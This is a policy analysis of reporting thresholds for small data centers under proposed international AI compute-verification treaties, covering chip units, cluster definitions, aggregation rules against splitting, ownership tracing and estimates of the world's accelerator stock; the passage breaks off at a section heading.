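# Reporting thresholds and small data centers in inspections of AI computing power

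## What inspectors count and what a threshold leaves out

A reporting threshold is the size below which a computing site need not tell inspectors what it holds. In an international agreement that limits AI by counting chips, the question of where to set the threshold would probably come up because inspectors had too few staff to visit every declared site. Exempting sites with fewer than, say, 500 AI chips would make the list much shorter. But nobody would then check how many chips the exempt sites held in total, and if chips went missing from a large site, their owner could say they had gone to a small one.

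No such inspectorate exists yet. The United States and China left their May 2026 summit in Beijing with a plan for government talks on AI safety, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the concerns that could unsettle those talks. In November, Britain was still urging nations to agree on a first principle, human control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the effort needs the support of both Washington and Beijing. The tools are unfinished too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, holds that the world lacks the technical and governance means to slow the field deliberately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues,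 2025) found that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies it describes. More than a year later, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still called for more research and testing.

Anyone drafting an exemption today works from written proposals, measurements of the world's stock of chips, and the record of other treaties. Of these, only the treaties have had inspectors, who counted missiles and visited chemical plants. Both are far larger than an AI chip, which fits in a rucksack.

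### The units, and why chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, measures an amount of arithmetic, such as the total used to train a model. FLOP/s measures the speed of hardware in operations per second.

The speed of AI chips is usually measured against Nvidia's H100. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one H100-equivalent at 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The paper is a full draft treaty with commentary, from a research institute that wants the development of superintelligence halted. An inspector who counts 400 chips may have found 400 H100-equivalents or 1,000, depending on the model, so the threshold's unit has to be specified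 as chips or H100-equivalents.

A site with 1,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At half that speed, it needs a little over three weeks to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the total above which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which give a figure for such a limit, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of those four also require a licence for hardware above a certain speed, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in one and 10¹⁸ in the other, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Licensing fast hardware supports the ban on large runs, because a forbidden run takes too long to be worth starting if the unmonitored hardware is slow enough.

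Governments worry about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues say they would rather regulate that directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so they use computing power as a proxy. Outsiders can at least check computing power. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that without a way to verify compliance, each signatory to an agreement has a reason to assume the worst of the others and cheat in turn. Chips also come through a narrow supply chain. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the packaging.

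An inspectorate could instead look for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered both approaches in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and put more trust in tracking chips. Covert buildings may be hard to find, and distributed training lets chips in many buildings train one model by exchanging updates over a network.

A chip count gives inspectors an upper limit on what a site could have computed. To find out what the site did compute, they need activity logs or some other way to observe the work itself.

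### The inspection cycle

The cycle begins when each government declares its sites in a register sent to the inspectorate. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the register gives the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The first register is due within 120 days of the agreement entering into force, and governments must update it at least every 90 days. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, declarations would bring most existing capacity under control, while searches and intelligence work would deal with whatever stays hidden.

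A site below the declaration threshold is exempt, so neither its address nor its serial numbers enter the register.

The inspectorate then chooses which sites to visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes different ways past treaties have rationed visits. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. Chemical weapons inspectors vary the length and intensity of their visits with the danger of the chemicals at a plant. An inspection threshold would be a cruder way to ration visits, since a site below it would still declare its chips but would be excluded from routine visits. Scher and colleagues address the shortage of inspectors by forbidding a country to spread its chips over more places than anyone can feasibly monitor.

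In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version of a site visit, inspectors count the chips and set up cameras, chiefly to ensure that declared chips do not leave the building. Wasil and colleagues add a check of the site's total FLOP/s and a search for signs of tampering. Even at a site far above the reporting threshold, the threshold can determine which buildings inspectors may enter. Suppose a company keeps 3,000 chips in one building and 400 in another. With a 500-chip threshold, it can keep inspectors out of the second building unless the treaty has an aggregation rule, which adds up chips across rooms, sites, networks or owners before the total is compared with the threshold.

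Counting a site's chips gives inspectors a list of identifiers and, if the total is near the declaration threshold, also determines whether the site must be declared. If the threshold is 500 chips, a site with 520 that sells 30 leaves the register, and the inspectorate loses track of the 490 remaining chips as well as the 30 sold.

Last, the inspectors match the ch
ips' identifiers against the site's declared inventory, and the inspectorate then compares the national total with records of production, trade and scrapping. The unexplained balance consists of chips known to have been made or imported that no declaration, export or scrapping record accounts for. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as a working one until the inspectorate has certified its destruction.

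The type of threshold affects whether inspectors can check a government's explanation for unaccounted-for accelerators. In a hypothetical example, a country has imported 100,000 accelerators. Its declared sites hold 90,000, it has exported 3,000, and 2,000 are certified as scrapped. The other 5,000 may be in several hundred ordinary server rooms or in one warehouse. If small sites are exempt from declaring, the government can say the accelerators are in server rooms, and the inspectorate has no list to check that against. If small sites must declare but are exempt from routine visits, the government has to provide addresses and serial numbers that account for all 5,000. If some of those look wrong, the inspectorate can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice on suspicion, provided that the treaty allows one at small sites.

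Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs, checking that declared computing follows the rules and ruling out undeclared computing. An inspection threshold weakens the first job at small sites, while a declaration threshold moves those sites into the second job, which is harder. Scher and colleagues use a single threshold of 16 H100-equivalents for both declaration and inspection, but drafters could set the two separately. The declaration threshold needs more care because lowering it later would require an inspectorate to find sites that have never appeared on a list. If it lowered only the inspection threshold, it would already have the addresses.

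### What a small site is

The term "small data center" covers places that have little in common. An enterprise server room might be a locked room at a bank or hospital with two or three accelerator servers, each holding eight chips. A university cluster might have a hundred chips that several departments share and students use from home. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that an installation of 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts and fits inside a 12-metre container.

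The operator of a small colocation hall rents out floor space, power and cooling to tenants who own the machines. A one-megawatt hall could house around 1,000 H100-equivalents, with cooling equipment like that on a hotel or a supermarket. The operator knows how much electricity each tenant uses but may not know which chips are in the racks, so a treaty has to specify whether the operator or the tenants make the declaration.

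Edge installations process data where it is produced, such as in the back room of a shop to analyse camera pictures, beside a production line to spot faulty parts, or at a telecom site. Many have one or two accelerators, often much weaker than an H100. A retailer with one such chip in each of 2,000 shops would add 2,000 addresses to a register but very little computing power to the total. A threshold in H100-equivalents easily excludes these sites, whereas requiring operators to declare every site with an accelerator would overwhelm the inspectorate.

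An inspector cannot infer the owner's intent from any of these descriptions. Most small sites are presumably exempt and do permitted work, so the inspectorate loses little by never seeing them.

Some sites follow the rules now but could be misused later. A university cluster might do protein research this year, and next year a ministry might ask the university to connect it to ten others. The hardware in the room need not change, so even a perfect inspection this year would find nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues try to cover this case by letting chips below their threshold stay undeclared only if nobody pools or networks them past the limit, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for prohibited training. These conditions are sensible, but it is hard to see how anyone would check them at a site whose location the inspectorate does not know.

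Some sites may also exist to hide chips. A government planning a forbidden training run could spread its accelerators across a dozen rooms, each just under the reporting threshold. This is diversion, which means moving chips or their use out of the declared and inspected stock for a purpose the agreement forbids. An exemption for small sites helps such a government mainly by making a breach harder to prove. If every accelerator site had to be declared, the inspectorate could prove a breach just by finding one undeclared room full of chips. With the exemption, it must also show that the room belongs with the other eleven, or that its chips did forbidden work.

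### For and against leaving them out

The practical case for exempting small data centers starts with the number of buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At 500 visits a year, inspectors could cover the larger sites in under three years, but the longer list would take 20 to 60. Many of those buildings hold no accelerators, but someone would have to establish which. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitors might be able to exclude a data center with only a small number of AI chips, because the aim is to catch large training runs. Inspections can also be intrusive. Inspectors in a hospital's server room would be close to patient records, and Wasil and colleagues warn that states may object to on-site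 inspections on grounds of privacy and sovereignty. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to uses of thousands of chips for months at a time, so that it can oversee frontier AI without intruding on smaller activities.

The argument against a threshold is that small sites add up. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of the world's stock. Scher and Thiergart withdraw much of what they concede. They argue that distributed training could join sites of around 5,000 chips into one large run, that a state intending to cheat would have good reason to do this, and that monitors may therefore have to watch even relatively small data centers. A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At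 that rate, a model that takes 900 accelerators to train today would take 100 in two years, over the same number of days. How much weight the objection deserves depends on how many accelerators the small sites hold in total, and public records leave hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, without a known owner.

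## Deciding what counts as one site and how to measure its size

A treaty has to define a site and choose a unit for its size before anyone can count the accelerators in small sites. Both choices affect who is exempt. Under a limit of 16 chips, thirty H100s spread over a university campus could be one declared site or three exempt ones, depending on where the treaty draws the boundary. Fifty A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator, would be far over that limit but just within a limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

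### The unit of size

A chip count is the easiest measure to inspect, since an inspector only needs to walk along the racks with a list of serial numbers. But a count doesn't reflect differences in speed, which widen with each new generation. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the earlier H100. It can also be unclear what counts as one chip. The B200 joins two pieces of silicon in one package, while Cerebras, an American chipmaker, sells a single processor the size of a dinner plate that, by the company's own figures, runs more than 100 times as fast as an H100.

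Counting operations per second deals with most of this, but the drafter then has to say which operations. Chips run faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second allows roughly 100,000 H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations and 50,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones. US export rules avoid the ambiguity with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its TPP for 8-bit work is almost the same, because the speed doubles as the length halves. Scher and colleagues define the H100-equivalent in TPP as well as in FLOP/s. TPP is safer than FLOP/s to write into a treaty, since chipmakers now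 also build for 4-bit arithmetic.

Neither measure counts memory, which limits how large a model a group of chips can hold during training. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to meet US limits on exports to China, has about 15% of the H100's speed but 96 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would exempt a room of 106 H20s, even though they have about eight times the memory of 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that every reporting threshold for clusters, proposed or enacted, had been based on computing speed alone.

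Electrical power is the one measure of a site's size that an outsider can take without entering the building. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about one kilowatt per H100, so a limit of 16 H100s would be about 16 kilowatts. But a power reading doesn't show whether the electricity is running AI chips or other equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, enough for some ten million H100s, though the mines may hold no AI chips. A limit in kilowatts also allows more computing as chips become more efficient. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s for 400 watts and the H100 at 989 trillion for 700 watts, an increase of about 80% in computation per watt in one generation.

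Power is more useful as a check on what a site declares. In a comment on a proposed US reporting rule, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), where Scher and colleagues work, asked for each cluster's total power use alongside its inventory of chips. A site that declares 15 H100s but draws 60 kilowatts would need to explain the difference, because 15 H100s need much less power than that.

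### Which chips count

The draft by Scher and colleagues defines AI chips as circuits designed mainly for AI, but the term may also cover hardware built for other purposes that owners can repurpose. The draft leaves the exact list to an annex. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they use the combined speed of a cluster to distinguish dangerous hardware from harmless hardware. The definition covers only chips made with manufacturing technology of 28 nanometres or finer. Nvidia's graphics chips reached that level in 2012, so very little hardware is old enough to be excluded.

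Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators and leave consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors to later research. Part of their reasoning on monitoring depends on this restriction, because older and general-purpose chips lack built-in security features.

The table below applies the draft treaty's two current limits, 16 H100-equivalents of speed and 1,280 GB of memory, to six Nvidia products, using the company's published figures.

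| Chip | Kind | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Most chips within the speed limit | Most chips within the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Accelerator | 989 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | Accelerator | 989 | 141 | 16 | 9 |
| A100 | Older accelerator | 312 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| H20 | Accelerator for China | 148 | 96 | 106 | 13 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstation card | about 500 | 96 | 31 | 13 |
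| RTX 4090 | Gaming card | 330 | 24 | 47 | 53 |

Leaving out older accelerators would be a mistake. Fifty A100s have nearly the computing power of 16 H100s, and companies that upgrade have a strong incentive to sell their old chips. Workstation cards are nearly equivalent to accelerators, and the RTX PRO 6000 has more memory than an H100.

Gaming cards are harder to classify. Scher and colleagues chose their limit partly to spare hobbyists, noting that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025 and that very few individuals own so many. But an RTX 4090 has a third of an H100's speed, so 48 of them would match 16 H100s, and at the launch price of $1,599 each they cost less than $80,000. A visual-effects studio could therefore exceed the limit without realizing it. If the treaty ignored gaming cards, a buyer could get the same computing power from shops that don't record serial numbers. The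 memory figure is also unreliable for these cards because workshops in China have refitted RTX 4090s with 48 GB.

One option is to ignore chips below a minimum speed, but manufacturers can design chips to fall just under it. After US export rules set a threshold at a TPP of 4,800 in October 2023, which the RTX 4090 slightly exceeded, Nvidia released a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, for the Chinese market. A limit on the total in a room is harder to evade, because a slower chip uses less of the allowance but also does less work. The sensible course is to count every chip that can train a model towards the site's total and set the per-chip minimum very low, so that it excludes only devices such as cameras and phones. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers could eventually become dangerous if training methods keep improving, but they oppose monitoring them, arguing that it would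 be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

### The covered chip cluster

The most detailed definition of a site is the "covered chip cluster" in the same November 2025 draft. A cluster must be above the size limit, and its chips must meet at least one of three conditions: they are in the same place, fast links join them, or they work together over a network. The definition's opening words, "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", are looser. Read literally, they would cover 17 H100s with 17 owners on different continents, so a final text should drop "any set of AI chips".

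The cluster definition requires **more than 16 H100-equivalents**. The original text put this limit at 15,840 trillion FLOP/s, which implies 990 trillion for each H100. The current text puts it at 15,824 trillion. The number 15,824 also appears in the definitions as the TPP of one H100, because both figures are 989 multiplied by 16. The cluster limit expressed as TPP is 253,184, and a drafter who used 15,824 instead would set the limit at a single chip.

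The words "more than" also matter because accelerators usually come in servers of eight. Two such servers hold exactly 16 H100s and are not a covered cluster, while three in one building are, according to the draft's own example. Another article allows chips to stay unmonitored if their capacity is "less than 16 H100-equivalents". An owner of exactly two servers is therefore neither covered nor clearly exempt, and two servers is probably one of the most common sizes for a small site.

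The draft doesn't say how close together chips must be to count as "physically co-located." Its example of three servers "residing in the same building" suggests that the building is the boundary, but a campus, a business park or two halls on either side of a road could be argued either way. One strength of the clause is that it covers chips that aren't networked. Twenty H100s still in their boxes in a distributor's warehouse count as a cluster, whereas a definition that depended on a network would miss them until someone connected them.

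Treating each building as a separate site no longer fits how the industry builds its largest clusters. Clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing the power and cooling of single data centers, and *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes Google, Cisco and Marvell turning to networks that join sites across regions. Sites of that size will be on the register anyway, but if a cluster were split across networked rooms of 15 chips, each room would be too small to register.

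**Links above 25 gigabits per second.** According to MIRI's post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a threshold of 25 Gbit/s is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center, so a household could not exceed it by accident.

The problem is that the draft measures speed by adding up the bandwidth between all the separate machines. A chain of 300 shops, each with an ordinary 0.1 Gbit/s connection, has 30 Gbit/s in total and would arguably count as a networked cluster. Measuring each cable separately would fix that, but two buildings could then stay under the limit by running several slower cables side by side. A limit on the total bandwidth between any two locations would avoid both problems.

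The clause **"networked to perform workloads together"** sets no minimum connection speed. It is meant to cover distributed training over slow connections, and as written it does. But whether it applies depends on what the chips are doing, which nobody can tell by examining the chips themselves.

MIRI came to see this as a loophole, since an evader could gather thousands of accelerators in small groups and deny that any of them worked together. The post's author reviewed the literature and built a simulator to predict how well a network scattered this way could train a model. The amendment that followed in April 2026 added a second limit, so a cluster now counts if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory (1,280 GB).

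Memory was chosen because the best chips for an evader are slow ones with a lot of it. A group of chips that can hold a whole model only occasionally needs to exchange updates with other groups. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, the full study behind the amendment, names the 80 GB version of the A100 as such a chip. In its scenarios, the memory limit cuts the largest model that one unregistered group can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. That works out at 14 bytes of memory per parameter, because training stores several working values alongside each parameter. To train a model of the same quality, the evader then needs about five times as many groups.

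The April post says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while the study, published in May, puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. The lower figure is better to quote because it is tied to a stated scenario. A government that wanted such a model badly enough could pay either way. The fivefold increase in sites is probably the greater obstacle, since every site needs a lease, a power supply and staff who might reveal the project.

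The amendment is also unclear about which memory counts. The treaty text limits "accelerator memory", but the post describes the limit as one on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind used in data-center accelerators. Workstation and gaming cards use a cheaper type, so 14 RTX PRO 6000s are a covered cluster under the treaty's wording but not under the post's. The treaty's wording is better, because the amount of memory on a card matters much more to an evader than the type.

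### Thresholds in other texts

Other drafters have set thresholds ranging from 16 H100s to 100,000. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required owners of very large clusters to report them to the US government. It covered machines in a single data center with links of over 100 Gbit/s and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have required quarterly reports and raised the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s. (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives 300 for the order itself.) President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

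*A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) are the two proposals that would license fast hardware. Both would also ban hardware above a higher speed. Koopmanschap and Barten extracted the figures below from the two proposals.

The newest threshold is in a November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another listed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold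 for "significant" at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. That is about 758 H100s, at a TPP of 15,824 each.

| Text | Threshold | Roughly, in H100s | What applies above it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁰ operations per second in one data center, links over 100 Gbit/s | 100,000 | Report to the US government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department reporting rule | 10²⁰ operations per second, links over 300 Gbit/s | 100,000 | Quarterly reports | Proposal from 2024, never in force |
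| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 100 and 10,000 | Licence, then ban | Proposal |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 1,000 and 100,000 | Licence, then ban | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents of speed, or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 | Declaration and monitoring | Proposal |
| BIS remote-access rule | TPP of 12,000,000 in one data center or several linked ones | 758 | Export licence, if the compute serves companies from listed countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |

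The conversions assume 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, the figures in the first four rows halve.

Only the BIS rule is in force, and it does not create a register. A data center with 50,000 H100s and no customers from the listed countries has nothing to report under it. The rule is useful to a treaty drafter as an example of aggregation, because it adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition depends on how an operator runs its sites and sets no minimum connection speed. The firm advises operators with several sites to work out whether the rule adds them together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Presumably many will separate it, which would be legal.

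The rule also shows how a small choice of words can change whether a threshold is met. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same operator. Their combined 1,000 is over the threshold, but each company alone is far below it. Morrison Foerster refers to compute provided to "companies", while a guide from another law firm, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, refers to compute provided to "an entity". A treaty should specify whether it adds customers' compute together.

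### Adding up by building, by network or by owner

Four invented cases show how much the result depends on the aggregation rule. The threshold in each is 16 H100-equivalents of speed, and the figure in brackets is the number of H100-equivalents counted toward that threshold under the rule.

| Case | By building | By network | By owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university has 10 H100s in each of three rooms, in separate buildings on one campus, with 100 Gbit/s fibre between them | Exempt (10) | Declared (30) | Declared (30) |
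| A colocation hall has 40 unrelated tenants with 12 H100s each and no links between them | Declared (480) | Exempt (12) | Exempt (12) |
| A retailer has 2 accelerators, each a tenth as fast as an H100, in each of 3,000 shops, which run separately | Exempt (0.2) | Exempt (0.2) | Declared (600) |
| A buyer has ten subsidiaries in ten cities, each with 15 H100s in its own room and no links between them | Exempt (15) | Exempt (15) | Declared (150), if the rule counts by parent company |

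The campus is the easiest case to get wrong through carelessness. If all three rooms were in one building, every rule would give 30. The network rule also depends on a setting that the university's technicians can change. If they cap the fibre at 20 Gbit/s, one declared site becomes three exempt ones, even though no chip has moved. A network rule should therefore use the maximum speed of the installed equipment, not its current setting.

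The 480 H100s in the colocation hall share a roof, a power supply and probably cable ducts, and a technician could connect the tenants' racks in an afternoon. Defining a site by network or by owner would not count these chips together. Defining it by building would, but it would also make the operator responsible for machines that belong to other people. That seems fair, since the operator could require each tenant, in the lease, to state which accelerators they bring in.

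Counting by owner goes too far with the retailer, since it would put 3,000 shops on the register for 0.2 H100-equivalents each. A minimum size per location would solve most of this problem. If the rule ignored any location with less than one H100-equivalent, unless its chips worked together with chips elsewhere, the retailer would drop out and the buyer with ten subsidiaries would stay in. An evader could respond by putting a single slow card in each of several hundred flats, but would have to pay considerable rent.

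The ten subsidiaries should worry a drafter most. The buyer has 150 H100s, more than nine times the limit, and neither the building rule nor the network rule would reveal this. Scher and colleagues' definition combines those two rules and does not mention ownership, so their draft would exempt these chips as long as they stayed unconnected. Connecting them later might take a software update and an ordinary internet line.

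A treaty can use all three rules, requiring a declaration when any of them gives a total above the threshold and keeping the per-location minimum to exclude shops and offices. Inspectors can apply the building and network tests with only a tape measure and a look at the cabling, but the owner test requires information they cannot find on site.

### Splitting to stay below the line

Financial regulators have dealt with the same trick for decades. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, counting a customer's transactions on the same day together. A customer with $30,000 can avoid this report by depositing $7,500 on each of four days. In 1986, Congress made it a crime, called structuring, to break up transactions in order to avoid the report, even if the money was earned honestly.

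The draft treaty has a similar ban in Article V, which forbids governments to break up, conceal or reassign chips to escape the duty to declare them. Like the bank's daily total, the definition of a cluster determines what is added together in ordinary cases, and the ban covers deliberate attempts to get around that definition.

A ban of this kind depends on proving a purpose. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he knew structuring was illegal, and Congress had to amend the law later that year. A government with a dozen rooms of 15 H100s could more plausibly give innocent reasons than Ratzlaf could, such as differing rents, scarce power, or departments that like to keep their own machines. The aggregation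 rule should therefore cover as many cases as possible without anyone having to ask why the chips are where they are.

Rules against splitting can also punish people who have nothing to hide. US tax authorities seized the bank accounts of shopkeepers who had kept their deposits under $10,000 but had earned the money legally. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to cases involving illegal money or an attempt to hide another crime. Similarly, some universities will have two departments with 15 H100s each for ordinary administrative reasons. The first response to an apparent split should therefore be an order to declare the chips, with penalties for owners who refuse or do it again.

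Splitting would be harder to detect under the treaty than at a bank. A bank sees every deposit, including the small ones, and must report suspicious transactions well below $10,000. No one monitors an exempt site this way, and the closest equivalent to the bank is whoever sold the chips or rents them out. Commenting on the proposed US reporting rule in 2024, MIRI asked the government to collect information on customers who use less computing power than the threshold, since that could be a sign of evasion. Under the draft treaty, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and aggregation, a provision aimed at sales above one H100-equivalent. Without records from sellers, a ban on splitting would be close to unenforceable, because each half of a split site looks exactly like an innocent small site.

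### Finding the true owner

Counting by owner works only if the inspectorate knows when differently named companies have the same parent, and commercial practice can make this hard to find out. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes how TikTok's Chinese owner got access to those chips in a Norwegian data center run by Nscale, a British company. Nscale's contract was with Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Based on Nvidia's published speed for the B200, 2,000 of these chips have about six times the TPP that BIS now calls significant.

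ByteDance used chips that Nscale owned. A rule that added up accelerators by legal owner would have counted all of them towards Nscale and none towards ByteDance. "Owner" in an aggregation rule therefore has to include whoever controls the use of the chips, whether through a lease, a long rental contract or a chain of subsidiaries. The drafter must also decide how to count joint ventures. If two companies each own half of a 20-chip site, the simplest safe answer is to count all 20 chips towards both.

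The BIS rule requires data centers, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). A treaty could similarly require sellers to record the ultimate parent of every buyer. But a seller knows only what the buyer's documents show, and company registers in many countries name only the immediate shareholders. Even governments that favour tracing owners have found it unpopular. In March 2025, for example, the US Treasury dropped a requirement for American companies to report the people who ultimately own them.

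These tools are aimed at companies that hide chips from governments, and they do much less against a government that is hiding chips itself. Its ministries, universities and state-owned firms can all be separate owners on paper, and it keeps the company register. Against a state, the better aggregate is the unexplained balance of chips for the whole country. That balance does not depend on who owns which room, but it helps only if inspectors know roughly how many chips ordinary small sites should hold.

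## Estimating how much computing power sits in small sites

Nobody has counted the accelerators in the world's small sites, so a drafter has to estimate the number by subtraction. Chip sales give a world total. A handful of companies own most of it, and perhaps half of it is in large data centers that researchers have located. The rest is an upper limit on what small sites hold, but a loose one, because it also includes the large sites that nobody has found yet.

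### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers, owned 71% of the computing power in its records at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

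The table below combines Epoch AI's estimates with a breakdown that Koopmanschap and Barten took from the same database.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Other | 3.4 million | 17% |
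| Total | 20.2 million | |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the total "20.2 million chips", but the unit is H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the same stock at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips can be much lower than the number of H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, for example, owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, which amounted to some 852,000 H100-equivalents because many were newer models. A drafter who sets a threshold in chips can't use the 20.2 million figure without converting it first.

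Not all of these chips were running. Installation takes weeks or months, and Epoch AI puts the operational stock at about 16 million H100-equivalents if the delay averages one quarter, or 12 million if it averages two. For a treaty that covers uninstalled chips, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, the total including those chips is the right starting point. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of that total, covers only five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), starts in 2022, and does not subtract retired chips. For most of its estimates, the top of the confidence interval is about twice the bottom.

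To estimate who owns Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI first divides Nvidia's revenue by average prices to find the number of chips sold. Nvidia doesn't publish a list of buyers, but it has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each of these customers' shares. They put Microsoft, for example, at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024, equivalent to 21% of its data-center revenue.

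Epoch AI then checks these shares against what the companies report spending on buildings and equipment. It raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because a constant share would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia during an AI boom. It also allows for discounts to hyperscalers. If they buy half of all the chips and pay 5 to 10% less than everyone else, they get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easier to allocate, because Epoch AI assigns them all to the company that designed them.

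These estimates don't examine small buyers directly. "Other" is the total minus the large owners' share, so any error in the large owners' share also changes "Other". One percentage point of the 20.2 million total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 12,500 sites with 16 each.

Epoch AI describes what "Other" contains but has no full breakdown. The most important group is probably the neoclouds, which are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips and number at least in the dozens. Nvidia also sells to what it calls sovereign AI projects, which governments outside the United States support. These projects made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of them, and many of those companies are neoclouds. The rest of "Other" includes businesses that want their own chips for privacy or control, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. It also includes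 Tesla, a large operator that reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

Two figures narrow this down slightly. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that holds for chips, those 15 have less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents, and at least 2.5 million belong to somebody else. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that these were not part of the largest customers' purchases, so they should be in "Other", and at the top of the range they would make up nearly half of it.

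### From owners to buildings

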